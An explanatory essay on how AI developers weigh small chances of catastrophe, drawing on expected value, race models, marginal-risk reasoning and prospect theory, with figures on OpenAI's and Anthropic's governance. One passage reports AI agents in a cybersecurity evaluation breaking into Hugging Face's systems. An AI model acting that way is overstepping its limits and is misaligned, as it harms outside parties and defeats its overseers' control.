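# How AI developers are likely to weigh small probabilities of catastrophe

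## The decision a developer faces

AI developers are the companies that build the most capable AI systems, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and the founders, executives, board members and senior researchers who make their decisions. These people repeatedly decide whether to start or continue a large training run, whether to let their own staff use the resulting model, and whether to release it to the public. Going ahead usually brings the company revenue, prestige and a lead over its rivals. It may also carry a small chance of catastrophe, meaning an AI failure that kills or disempowers a large share of humanity. Most of the people harmed would have had no part in the decision.

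Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, compares a developer's decision to one made during a taxi ride. A drawbridge has begun to rise, and the driver asks the family in the back seat whether to jump it. Jumping would save five minutes but carries a 1% chance of a crash that kills everyone in the car. Any sane passenger would decline. Häggström applies the comparison to Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, who in August 2025 was about to decide whether to release the model GPT-5. A product useful to many millions of people is a much larger benefit than five minutes saved, but the stakes were also much larger, at eight billion lives instead of four, and nobody had a reliable estimate of the risk. The driver also asked the passengers first, whereas Altman did not ask the people he might put at risk. Häggström concludes that Altman had an even stronger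 duty of restraint than the driver. Predicting what somebody in Altman's position is likely to do depends more on evidence than on ethics.

### Expected value and expected utility

The usual starting point for such choices is expected value: multiply the value of each possible outcome by its probability and add up the results. Suppose that going ahead brings a developer a gain of 100 with probability 99% and a loss L with probability 1%, and that holding back brings nothing. The expected value of going ahead is then

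0.99 × 100 − 0.01 × L = 99 − 0.01 × L

which comes to zero at L = 9,900. If the loss is smaller than that, the gamble pays on average; if it is larger, it does not. A 1% chance of disaster is therefore a reason to refuse only when the disaster is at least 99 times as bad as success is good. For any gain G and loss L, the gamble breaks even when the probability of disaster equals G / (G + L), the break-even probability. With a gain of 100 and a loss of 900 it is 10%, and with a loss of 99,900 it is 0.1%.

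Katja Grace describes a similar case in AI Impacts' *Incentives to create AI systems known to pose extinction risks* (2022). Someone has to deploy the largest model to date or try to call the project off. They believe that models become a threat to humanity at some scale, but they don't know which, and they put the chance that this model is dangerous at 1%. Humanity's future matters a great deal to them, but less than ten times as much as keeping their job, so they deploy. By the arithmetic above, if calling off the project would end their career, they would have to value humanity's future about a hundred times as much as that career to do it.

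Expected value treats every unit of gain or loss as equally important, but people usually don't. Many would take $40 for certain over an even chance of $100 or nothing, although the gamble is worth $50 on average. Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs*, which proposes training AI systems to choose this way, attributes the preference to diminishing marginal utility, meaning that each additional dollar adds less value than the one before. Expected utility accounts for this by replacing each amount with its value to the person. If that value grows with the square root of the money, the certain $40 scores about 6.3 and the gamble only 5. The same rule makes a developer more careful. Suppose a developer with wealth of 10,000 has a 99% chance of gaining 100 and a 1% chance of a large loss. Under the square-root rule, the developer breaks even when that loss is about 7,440, compared with 9,900 under expected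 value.

A catastrophe also ends every later opportunity. *Prospect-Theory Behavior from Bellman Optimality in MDPs with Catastrophic States* (2026) models a decision maker who faces a series of gambles and can fall into an irreversible state. The decision maker neither dislikes risk as such nor distorts probabilities, but gives possible losses extra weight near that state because falling into it forfeits all later gains. A developer who hopes to earn another 100 from each of thirty later releases should add those 3,000 to L. The model is a benchmark and does not explain how people actually behave, but it shows that some caution that looks excessive in a single gamble is correct in a long series.

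### Estimating, weighing and counting

A developer who reasons in this way has to estimate the probability of catastrophe, p, give p the right weight in the choice, and decide whose losses to count in L. Each step can go wrong on its own. If a catastrophe would cause total losses of 20,000 across everyone and has a true probability of 1%, the expected loss is 200. This exceeds the expected gain of 99, so a developer who gets all three steps right holds back.

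Now suppose the developer believes that p is 0.1%. The expected loss falls to 20, and the developer goes ahead. A second developer knows that p is 1% but weighs it as if it were 0.3%, which makes the expected loss 60, and also goes ahead. A third estimates p correctly and gives it full weight but counts only its own share of the loss, say one hundredth, so its expected loss is 2 and it goes ahead too. An outside observer sees the same release in all three cases, but the cause matters because better evidence about the danger might change the mind of a developer who underestimates it and would not sway one who counts only their own losses.

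The probability of catastrophe is hard to estimate because no catastrophe of this kind has ever happened. Some researchers may never form an estimate. In *Four mindset disagreements behind existential risk*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, one contributor doubts that most machine-learning researchers hold anything like a probability of catastrophe, and suspects that many filter the idea out for lack of evidence, though this is an opinion without a survey behind it. Companies do have formal procedures. OpenAI states in its *Frontier Governance Framework* of May 2026 that it estimates the severity and probability of harm from cyberattacks, from chemical, biological and similar weapons, and from loss of control over a model. It sorts models into tiers by what they can do, and decides whether a model has reached a new tier partly by "holistic judgment". The framework gives no figure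 for an acceptable probability, and the harms it covers start at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident, which is far below a catastrophe.

A person can know that a chance is 1% and still treat it as nothing, or as far more than 1%. Psychologists call the influence that an outcome has on a choice its decision weight. Companies can also weigh the same chance differently. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) includes among its unsolved problems how to make developers consistently apply their criteria for accepting risk, so two companies with the same estimate may well reach opposite decisions.

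The harm a catastrophe would do to people other than the developer is an externality, because the developer doesn't bear it. AI Impacts points out that a person can sincerely want humanity to survive and still take more risk than is good for society, because they would bear so little of the harm. Competition can make this harm count even less in the decision. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models a race in which a catastrophe strikes winner and loser alike, so its size doesn't affect how each player compares waiting with deploying.

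Different kinds of evidence bear on the three steps:

| Step | What can go wrong | Evidence that bears on it |
|---|---|---|
| Estimating p | The estimate is too low, too high or missing | Developers' own statements; studies of overconfidence in chief executives; earlier cases from science and engineering |
| Weighing p | The chance has more or less influence than its size warrants | Experiments with stated probabilities; experiments in which people learn about rare events from experience |
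| Counting losses | Losses to other people drop out | Models of self-interest and of races; experiments on power |

The three steps overlap. Someone who has watched fifty releases go well may both lower their estimate of the probability of catastrophe and stop thinking about the danger. Developers' past behavior reflects all three steps at once, which makes it the most relevant evidence but also the hardest to interpret.

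### How small is small

A "small" chance can mean one in a million for a single release or several percent over a decade. Häggström calculates that if GPT-5 had a one-in-a-million chance of killing all eight billion people, releasing it would kill 8,000 people on average. Including future generations, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom conservatively estimates at 10^16 people, raises the expected toll to 10 billion. Häggström does not rest his case on either number. Multiplying a minute probability by an enormous loss comes close to Pascal's Wager, the argument that even a slim chance of an infinite reward should decide how a person lives, and decision theorists still dispute whether such calculations should settle a choice. He would not object to the release if the probability were 10^-30.

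At the other end of the scale, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson proposed the name "Faust parameter" for the highest probability of extinction at which a person would let AI development continue, and gave his own as 2%. He reasons that other dangers already threaten humanity and that AI might avert some of them. In the example above, this would mean that holding back no longer guarantees an outcome of zero.

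Aaronson's 2% refers to AI development as a whole. Häggström warns against applying it to each release separately, because the risks add up. If each release independently has a chance p of causing a catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe in n releases is 1 − (1 − p)^n. At 1 in 1,000 per release, the chance over 50 releases is about 4.9%.

| Chance per release | After 10 releases | After 50 releases | After 100 releases |
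|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 0.005% | 0.01% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1.0% | 4.9% | 9.5% |
| 1 in 100 | 9.6% | 39.5% | 63.4% |
| 2 in 100 | 18.3% | 63.6% | 86.7% |

If each release carries a 2% chance of catastrophe, a catastrophe becomes more likely than not by the 35th release. The same formula can convert the risk over a whole period into a risk per release. With fifty releases in a decade, a 10% chance of catastrophe over the decade is equivalent to a 1 in 475 chance per release, although the second figure sounds much less alarming.

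The figure in the table assumes that the risks of the releases are independent, which is a strong assumption. The main uncertainty may be whether the training method shared by all the models is fatally flawed. In that case, fifty releases might be little more dangerous than one, and each uneventful release would be some evidence that the method is sound. But if the danger grows with a model's abilities, early releases provide little evidence about later ones, and the total risk can be well above the figure in the table.

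A developer who goes by expected value will hardly care whether releases are assessed one at a time or fifty together, since the gains add up along with the risks. The difference matters a great deal to a developer with a cut-off. One who ignores every chance below 1% will accept a 1-in-1,000 risk fifty times in a row, but would have refused the combined risk of 4.9% if all fifty releases had been a single decision.

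Published estimates use different definitions of catastrophe and cover different time spans. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, the estimated chance of a catastrophic outcome was above 5% for all 24 risks, even assuming that companies and governments took cost-effective precautions. Forecasting tournaments had produced estimates of 0.01% to 0.35% for catastrophe by 2030. The survey's threshold for catastrophe was a million deaths, while one of the tournaments used 800 million. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) cites a 2023 survey in which the median AI researcher gave a 5% chance of extinction or similarly permanent disempowerment, with no deadline specified.

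### Who takes the decision

A release is the last of many choices, potentially hundreds, as *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) points out. Before it, someone has chosen which training environments to filter, which tests to run and which incidents to class as minor. Developers have begun to treat the earlier stages as separate decisions. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) distinguishes research, internal deployment and external deployment. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) calls for structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run (training in which a model learns from rewards) continues. According to a Chinese news report, IT之家's *OpenAI提出前沿AI训练安全指导原则* (2026), OpenAI also proposed that several senior managers should each be able to veto such a run.

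Some of these choices are so routine that the people making them would not call them gambles. On June 27, 2026, OpenAI staff traced suspicious activity by AI agents to a cybersecurity evaluation and advised that there was no need to stop it. The agents then broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. The critics' group Not For Private Gain (2026) recounts the episode in its report on OpenAI's governance.

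More senior people make the decisions about the most dangerous models. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that Astra was the company's first model to reach its "Critical" level for cybersecurity, meaning it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025, an internal group of company leaders recommends safeguards for such a model, top management accepts or rejects the recommendation, and a committee of the board oversees the result. The committee can also halt a release, and its chair, Zico Kolter, testified that it had twice formally requested a delay. Not For Private Gain doubts that the committee can do much more, since its members are part-time and there is no public sign of dedicated staff.

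Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the chief executive and a "Responsible Scaling Officer" make the final decision. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company, must also approve when the case for going ahead relies heavily on marginal risk, meaning how little the company adds to a danger that its rivals create anyway. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the filing for its stock market listing, the trust generally elects a majority of the directors, and a company owned by the founders will have 50.1% of the votes on matters that go to stockholders generally. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads this as leaving the founders largely in charge, and able to overrule the trust if the employees side with them.

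The two companies' directors also have different legal duties about whose losses to consider. On safety and security decisions, OpenAI's directors must consider only the company's mission, which is to make advanced AI benefit all of humanity. Anthropic's directors have to balance stockholders' financial interests against the company's stated public purpose and the interests of the people its conduct affects.

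Investors rarely vote on a release. Anthropic's strategic business partners, for instance, mostly hold shares without voting rights. Investors' influence comes through money, and Rosenbacke and colleagues argue that capital has so far rewarded speed. For example, one estimate puts the computing agreements Anthropic entered in the eleven months to August 2026 at up to $517 billion. Outside evaluators have even less power. At most laboratories, Rosenbacke and colleagues write, they can ask, warn or publish, but they cannot stop anything.

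No experiment has tested how AI executives weigh a small chance of catastrophe. The closest work is a literature review, *Human biases and remedies in AI safety and alignment contexts* (Roy-Stang and Davies, 2025), which covers biases that could affect developers. For example, people tend to judge how likely an event is by how easily examples come to mind, which might make them underrate extinction because nobody can remember one. Roy-Stang and Davies propose studies to test whether such biases operate in AI companies as they predict. Until somebody runs them, most of the evidence has to come from volunteers in laboratories, chief executives in other industries, and scientists and engineers on earlier dangerous projects. The volunteers usually play for small sums. The chief executives are closer to AI executives in wealth and power, but for most of them the worst realistic outcome was the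 ruin of a company.

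## What private incentives alone predict

Suppose a developer knows the true probability of catastrophe, weighs it correctly, and cares only about what happens to itself. No real developer is quite like this, but the case is a useful baseline. If even this developer would take large risks, we don't need psychology to explain recklessness.

### Private and social break-even points

Such a developer goes ahead as long as the probability of catastrophe, p, is below the break-even probability, G / (G + L). With a gain (G) of 100 and a private loss (L) of 9,900, the break-even probability is 1%. If the same catastrophe means a loss of 9,999,900 for humanity as a whole, and the gain is still 100, humanity's break-even probability is only 0.001%. A developer who ignores this externality and counts only its own loss would accept a thousand times more risk than humanity should.

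This comparison is a little unfair to the developer because it leaves out the benefits to others. Users often get more out of a model than they pay for it. If the release is worth 10,000 to everyone combined, humanity's break-even probability rises to about 0.1%, and the developer's is ten times too high rather than a thousand times. When the probabilities are small, this ratio is roughly the developer's share of the total gain (here 1%) divided by its share of the total loss (here about 0.1%). A developer with equal shares of both would have the same break-even probability as humanity, and one that received very little of the gain might be too cautious.

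### What a company can lose

If a company causes more damage than it is worth, it goes bankrupt, its shareholders lose the value of their shares, and some victims get nothing. This limited liability caps the company's L at what the company is worth, no matter how large the disaster is.

The ceiling is now very high for the most valuable developers. When Anthropic went public in November 2026, its shares opened at $111.50, briefly valuing the company at more than $2 trillion (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic shares jump 34% at open in record Nasdaq debut*). They closed that day at just over $97 (Stan, 2026, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*), which implies a value of about $1.7 trillion.

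A disaster could still do far more damage than this. The economist Charles Jones notes in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025) that American policymakers value a life at around $10 million. At that value, an incident that killed a million people would do $10 trillion of damage, about six times what Anthropic was worth that evening.

Suppose a release would earn a company of this size $10 billion but might cause such an incident. The break-even probability is 0.1% if all the damage is counted, but about 0.6% for the company, which can lose only its $1.7 trillion. If the release might instead kill all eight billion people, the break-even probability for humanity falls to about 1 in 8 million at the same dollar value per life, while the company's stays at 0.6%. For a start-up worth $50 billion, the break-even probability would be about 17%.

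More valuable companies therefore have more reason to be careful. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $17 billion. If postponing a release cost it a tenth of that, the delay would be worth it to avoid a 0.1% chance of losing the whole company, provided the company was worth more than $1.7 trillion.

But Anthropic has also committed to spend $895.4 billion on computing and infrastructure, with $70 billion due within 12 months, according to the Associated Press' *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (2026). Revenue at the third quarter's level would total $68 billion over a full year. The company isn't about to run out of money, since it raised a record $81.3 billion by selling shares (CBS News, *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*, 2026). But paying for the rest will take much more revenue, and the company's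 growth slowed and it returned to an operating loss, according to Nolan's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026).

With commitments like these, a company that holds back loses money. If it would lose 50, going ahead is the better choice as long as (1 − p) × 100 − p × 9,900 is more than −50, which is true for p below 1.5% instead of 1%. If holding back would bankrupt the company, its shareholders lose nothing more by going ahead, so any chance of success looks worth taking. Studies of stock options and of bankers' losses test whether executives behave this way.

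Governments could make developers pay for the harm they cause. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* models a two-player race in which liability prevents reckless deployment once it reaches twice the cost of the catastrophe to one player. No company could pay that much, and no court would exist after an extinction to demand it. The paper argues that liability would still deter developers because they can't tell in advance whether a flawed system will cause a survivable disaster or an extinction. This is plausible for disasters that cost less than the company is worth. Beyond that point, a larger penalty doesn't increase what shareholders stand to lose.

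### Developers would die too

The people who run a company have more to lose than their shares. A catastrophe that killed everyone would kill them and their families, so perhaps they already take much of the harm into account.

How much risk of death a selfish person should accept depends on what they get in return. *The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones, 2023) studies a society in which AI makes consumption grow by 10% a year but adds a 1% chance of extinction each year it is used. The 1% is an illustration, not an estimate. Everyone shares equally in the growth and the danger, so the best choice for society is also best for each selfish member.

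An average American consumes about $40,000 a year, and Jones values a year of life at about $250,000, or roughly six years' consumption. Another year of AI is worth having if the 10% growth it brings exceeds the 1% risk multiplied by the value of a year of life, which comes to 6% at the start. As people get richer, a year of life becomes worth more years of consumption, and they should stop AI once it is worth ten, because the risk then offsets the growth.

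How soon this happens depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value. If every doubling of consumption improves a person's life by the same amount, which economists call logarithmic utility, people should use the AI for 40 years. By then they consume 55 times as much and have taken a 1-in-3 chance of extinction. If each doubling is worth half as much as the one before, they should stop after four and a half years, with consumption up by 57% and a total risk of 4%. If the annual risk is 2% instead of 1%, they should never start, even with logarithmic utility, because 2% × 6 is more than 10%.

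In a second version of the model, extinction is a single risk that people take when they adopt the AI. Jones calculates the highest risk worth accepting:

| Value of each further doubling of consumption | 10% growth | Infinite consumption at once | 10% growth and lives of 200 years instead of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost the same as the last | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| Half the last | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
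| A quarter of the last | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

In the lower two rows, even infinite consumption justifies only a small risk, because consumption can improve a life only up to a limit, and an average American already has most of that benefit. Longer lives have no such limit. Death takes years away and better medicine adds them, so the two can be weighed directly against each other. *The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) also finds that someone choosing on humanity's behalf would often prefer not to build AI that can do every job, unless the benefits of consumption have no upper limit.

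AI executives are much richer than the average American, and Jones points out that rich people should be less willing to gamble with their lives. By his formulas, if each doubling of consumption adds half as much to well-being as the last, someone with average consumption should accept up to a 7.7% risk of death to double it permanently. Someone who consumes 100 times the average, or $4 million a year, should accept at most 0.07%. If every doubling adds the same amount (logarithmic utility), the difference is smaller, with limits of 10.4% and 6.1%.

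So the objection is a strong argument against the idea that executives would risk extinction for money. A founder who owns 1% of a $1.7 trillion company has $17 billion, and it's hard to see what another $17 billion would buy that is worth even a slight risk of death. But some executives may care more about power, scientific achievement or a place in history, and Jones's model doesn't cover how quickly the value of gaining more of these declines.

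The executive's own loss may also be smaller than it appears. AI Impacts notes that in many scenarios the catastrophe comes decades after the decisions that caused it. Somebody who expects to live another 40 years and thinks the danger is 30 years away stands to lose only a quarter of their remaining life. A catastrophe that killed a third of humanity might well spare them, particularly if they were rich enough to protect themselves. Even an executive who was certain to die would, on private incentives alone, count only their own death and not anyone else's.

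A longer life may be the selfish benefit that matters most to someone who already has everything else. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), the philosopher Nick Bostrom calculates how much risk this benefit could justify, considering only people alive today, who have about 40 years left on average. If AI far more capable than humans kept everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, they could expect to live about 1,400 more years. Launching it immediately would increase their life expectancy if (1 − p) × 1,400 is more than 40, where p is the probability that it kills everyone. This holds for any p below 97%. If AI added only 20 years, the limit would be 33%.

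The 97% limit applies if people value a year of life in the distant future as much as next year. If they instead value each year 3% less than the one before, a rate Bostrom uses elsewhere in the paper, the limit drops to about 44%.

Both limits compare launching now with never launching, but a developer can usually wait. Someone with an average of 40 years left has roughly a 2.5% chance of dying within a year. If launching today carries a 10% risk, they should wait a year when safety research would bring the risk below about 7.7%. A healthy executive whose chance of dying this year is 0.25% should wait even if the risk would only fall to 9.7%. Bostrom concludes that old, sick and poor people should generally want an earlier launch than people who are comfortable and secure. In many of his scenarios, the best plan is to develop the system quickly and then pause for months or a few years before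 deploying it fully.

For a rich and healthy executive, then, self-interest is mostly a reason to be patient, at least if nobody else can launch first.

### Races between developers

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and μ and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus safety wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team gets 1 if it wins safely, 1 − e if a rival wins safely, and 0 if there is a disaster, where e is the enmity between the teams. At e = 1, a rival's success is as bad for a team as a disaster.

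Suppose none of the n teams knows how capable anybody is, itself included. A team that lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ, and winning in a rival's place is worth s × e. But the team would have won anyway with probability 1/n, and in that case its AI is now more dangerous by ε. The advantage and the cost balance when s = μ / (e × n), so the chance of disaster is

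1 − μ / (e × n)

or zero if this is negative. With μ = 1 and maximum enmity, the chance of disaster is 50% for two teams and 80% for five. Halving the enmity brings it down to zero for two teams and to 60% for five.

In this example, more information raises the chance of disaster from 50% to 67%, whether the two bitter rivals know only their own capabilities or each other's as well. A team that knows it is weak takes more risks to make up for it, and a leader that knows a rival is close behind cuts safety to stay ahead.

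These teams fully account for their own losses in a disaster and still take enormous risks. *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn 2025) finds the same in a different model, where each developer decides how far to loosen the restrictions on its technology. Looser restrictions make the technology stronger, but loosening them past an unknown threshold destroys everyone. The total danger depends only on the developer with the loosest restrictions. A more careful rival therefore reduces its own chance of winning without making anyone safer, so it loosens its restrictions to match.

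As a result, the most reckless developer sets the safety level for all developers. Suppose two developers are competing, and being 10% stronger than its rival would make a developer about 1.3 times as likely to win. If both value winning at a hundredth of what they would lose in a catastrophe, the chance of catastrophe is about 0.7%. If just one values winning at a tenth of that loss, the chance rises to 6.7%. The cautious developer loosens its restrictions to match its rival's, even though its own preferences haven't changed.

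The danger also grows when a small lead does more to decide who wins. If a 10% advantage makes a developer 17 times as likely to win, the chance of catastrophe is 42%. A lone developer offered the same prize for certain would refuse any risk above 9%. These figures apply if the developers settle on the safest outcome that competition allows. Polborn's model has another stable outcome in which nobody takes any precautions, because one developer's precautions achieve nothing if the others take none.

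The models differ on whether more competitors make a race more dangerous. In Polborn's model, the danger is usually greatest with two developers. With five, the 42% falls to 32%, because in a larger field a little extra recklessness is less likely to decide who wins. Each developer's own death is just as bad for it however many others die, so adding competitors doesn't weaken that reason for caution. A later paper, *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026), presents a model in which more competitors increase the danger. Companies in that model divide limited resources between speed and safety, and when the industry's fixed resources are spread over more companies, a larger share goes to speed.

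The newer model seems closer to how AI companies work, since they have to divide staff and computing power between making their AI systems better and making them safer. Still, neither result is firm enough to show whether a merger between two developers would reduce the risk. The effect of rivalry is much clearer, since developers in all three models take risks they would refuse without competitors.

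In the 2026 model, companies keep racing once there are more than a certain number of them, even though each expects success to do more harm than good. Dziuda explains in an article by UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where two of the three researchers behind the model work, that a catastrophe would hit a company whether or not it took part, so it might as well take part and hope to win. This could explain why some AI executives warn about the danger and ask for regulation while spending billions on development. Rules that bind everyone would let them slow down without falling behind.

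### "Others will build it anyway"

Dziuda's explanation depends on marginal risk, the amount by which one company's participation raises the total chance of catastrophe. Suppose a company's rivals create a 10% chance of catastrophe on their own, and the chance rises to 10.2% if the company joins them. The marginal risk is 0.2 percentage points. If the company's private loss from a catastrophe is 9,900, joining adds about 20 to its expected loss. Joining also brings a gain of 100 if there is no catastrophe, which is worth about 90 in expectation. The company therefore joins, although it would not accept a 10.2% risk if it were the only developer.

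If a company counted the whole loss to humanity, 9,999,900, the same 0.2-point increase in risk would add about 20,000 to its expected loss, far more than the gain unless the benefits to others were very large. Such a company might still join if it expected to make the race safer. If its participation lowered the total risk from 10% to 9.5%, the expected loss to humanity would fall by about 50,000.

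Marginal-risk reasoning can leave everybody worse off even when each company estimates the risk correctly. Suppose the chance of catastrophe is 10% whether one company builds the technology or five do. Each company's marginal risk is then zero, and all five build it. Each company's expected payoff is 0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 9,900, or −900, compared with zero if none of them had built it.

The answer also changes a lot if rivals react. If one more competitor makes the others hurry and the total risk rises from 10% to 12%, joining adds 198 to the company's own expected loss and brings in only 88, so self-interest alone is enough reason to stay out. A company that wants to join has an obvious motive to assume that its rivals won't react, and it can't easily check. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues expect that rivals may either speed up or slow down, and according to UChicago Harris, they should slow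 down if one company can credibly commit to going slower and more safely.

*The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that if the danger is large enough, each side may prefer to hold back as long as the other does too. In a prisoner's dilemma, which is how people often describe the AI race, each side does better by racing whatever the other does. If the essay is right, neither side sacrifices anything when both hold back, but each needs some way to check on the other. A model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) supports this view, finding that mutual restraint is stable when the expected damage from a badly designed AI is greater than the advantage of being first.

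*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* argues that that model applies only before a race has begun. Once a rival is speeding ahead, waiting no longer protects anyone from the rival's mistakes, so how bad a catastrophe would be no longer affects a company's decision. A smaller disaster along the way would not stop the race either, since the winner would still take nearly everything. But this holds only if a company's own choice doesn't change the chance of catastrophe. A company that adds to the danger by deploying early, or that could realistically get its rivals to wait, still has a selfish reason to hold back.

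### The lowest estimate decides

The analysis so far assumes that every developer knows the true risk. In reality their estimates differ, and this creates a problem even for unselfish developers. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, consider several people who want only the common good and who each have the power to start something that affects everyone. If each follows their own judgment, they will start it more often than they should, because one person who underestimates the harm can start it alone.

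Suppose a release has a 2% chance of causing a catastrophe, and every developer agrees that anything above 1% is too much. Each estimates the risk independently and has a 20% chance of wrongly putting it below 1%. With five developers, the chance that at least one goes ahead is 1 − 0.8^5, or 67%, and with ten it is 89%. Real developers read the same research and hire from the same companies, so their mistakes are probably correlated, which would make the increase smaller.

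Once the most optimistic developer has started, the marginal risk each other developer adds by joining also falls. A company that put the risk at 3% and would never have gone first can then correctly say that somebody else is building the technology anyway.

Bostrom and colleagues recommend a principle of conformity, which discourages people from acting alone. A developer about to launch something that four equally well-informed rivals have declined to launch should at least suspect that its own estimate of the risk is too low. The essay *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* objects that history does not support the principle, and points out that Bostrom and colleagues concede this. But the historical record is a poor guide to the risk of extinction. Humanity survived every past case of somebody going ahead alone, including the ones that went badly, and nobody would be around to record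 a case it did not survive.

The problem is reversed when any one person can stop a project, because the outcome then depends on the highest estimate of the risk. Suppose five managers at a company can each veto a training run. If the true risk is an acceptable 0.5% and each has a 20% chance of estimating it at above 1%, they will block the run two times in three. However, their vetoes apply only to their own company, and a rival with a lower estimate can still go ahead.

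## How people weigh small probabilities they are told

Psychologists have mostly studied decision weights by offering people simple gambles and telling them the exact probability of every outcome. These choices are called decisions from description. The best-known account of them is prospect theory, which Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published in 1979 and revised in 1992.

### How prospect theory works

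Under expected utility theory, people judge an outcome by how much wealth it would leave them with. Tversky and Kahneman (1992), in *Advances in Prospect Theory*, assume instead that people judge it as a gain or loss from a reference point, usually their present situation. For example, a founder whose shares fall from $20 billion to $17 billion feels $3 billion poorer, even though they are still very rich.

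Each gain or loss x then has a subjective value v:

v(x) = x^0.88 for gains

v(x) = −2.25 × (−x)^0.88 for losses

Because of the exponent, a gain or loss that is twice as large matters only about 1.84 times as much. The factor of 2.25 represents loss aversion, the tendency for a loss to hurt more than an equal gain pleases. When Tversky and Kahneman offered volunteers a bet with an even chance of losing $100, the typical volunteer wanted a possible win of $202 to accept it.

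People also replace each probability p with a decision weight w:

w(p) = p^c / (p^c + (1 − p)^c)^(1/c)

where c is 0.61 for gains and 0.69 for losses. Rare events get more weight than their probability, and likely events get less:

| Stated probability | Weight of a gain | Weight of a loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5.5% | 4.0% |
| 5% | 13% | 11% |
| 50% | 42% | 45% |
| 95% | 79% | 85% |
| 99% | 91% | 95% |

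Tversky and Kahneman's explanation is that people notice a change in probability most near impossibility or certainty. Going from no chance of a prize to a 10% chance makes more of an impression than going from 30% to 40%.

The parameters are medians from 25 graduate students at Berkeley and Stanford, who chose between sure amounts and gambles of up to $400. Tversky and Kahneman endorse the weighting formula only for probabilities between 5% and 95%, so the 4% weight for a 1% loss is an extrapolation, and it only roughly fits the students' choices at 1%. The median student found a 1% chance of losing $400 as bad as losing $14 for certain, where the formulas give $10, and a 1% chance of losing $200 as bad as losing $3, where they give $5.

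Together, the values and weights produce what Tversky and Kahneman call the fourfold pattern of risk attitudes. The students' median answers for gambles of $100 show it well:

| | Chance to gain $100 | Chance to lose $100 |
|---|---|---|
| 5% (worth $5 on average) | As good as a sure $14, so people seek the risk | As bad as losing a sure $8, so people avoid the risk |
| 95% (worth $95 on average) | As good as a sure $78, so people avoid the risk | As bad as losing a sure $84, so people seek the risk |

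The pattern explains why the same person might buy both lottery tickets and insurance. Of the 25 students, 22 showed all four parts of it. When a loss had a probability of 10% or less, the students avoided the risk in 80% of their choices.

### Why the theory first predicts caution

A developer with a 99% chance of gaining 100 and a 1% chance of losing L faces a small chance of a loss, which is where people tend to be cautious. By the formulas, the gain gets a weight of about 91% and the loss a weight of about 4%. The developer is indifferent when

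0.912 × 100^0.88 = 2.25 × 0.0397 × L^0.88

which gives an L of about 1,400, compared with 9,900 by expected value.

Most of the difference comes from the decision weights, which alone would lower the limit from 9,900 to 2,300. Loss aversion alone would lower it to 4,400, and the two together lower it to about 1,000. The exponent then raises it to 1,400, because a very large loss doesn't feel quite as bad as its size would suggest.

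*A Black Swan Hypothesis* (Lee, Park and colleagues, 2024) gives an everyday example of the same caution. Someone who faces a 1% chance of losing 1,000 can insure against it for 15. That is more than the expected loss of 10, but according to prospect theory most people would buy the insurance. With the median parameters, they would pay up to about 26.

If developers behaved like Tversky and Kahneman's students, they would turn down many gambles that are good for them on average, which is the opposite of what critics of the AI industry worry about.

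### Treating a small chance as zero

Prospect theory also allows for people who ignore a small chance completely. *Prospect Theory* (Kahneman and Tversky, 1979) suggests that people simplify a gamble before they evaluate it, for example by rounding the probabilities or dropping outcomes that seem too unlikely to matter. Their 1992 paper adds that people may either greatly overweight a very small probability or neglect it altogether. A developer who rounds 1% down to zero treats the gamble as a sure gain of 100 and goes ahead whether L is 10,000 or 10 billion.

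In the same experiments, some people ignore a small probability and others overweight it. McClelland, Schulze and Coursey (1993), in *Insurance for Low-Probability Hazards*, had people bid real money for insurance against a $4 loss, with probabilities between 1% and 90%. The average bid was close to the expected loss except at 1%, where some people bid nothing and others bid far more than the 4 cents the insurance was worth. When the researchers raised the loss to $40 and kept the probability at 1%, the bids split in much the same way, and they were still split after 50 rounds of practice.

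An average decision weight is misleading for small probabilities. If half of all developers treated a 1% chance as zero and the other half treated it as 4%, the average weight would be 2%. That average would suggest developers are mildly cautious, even though half of them would go ahead no matter how bad the catastrophe was. The half that ignores the risk matters more, because a single company can start something dangerous without the others' consent.

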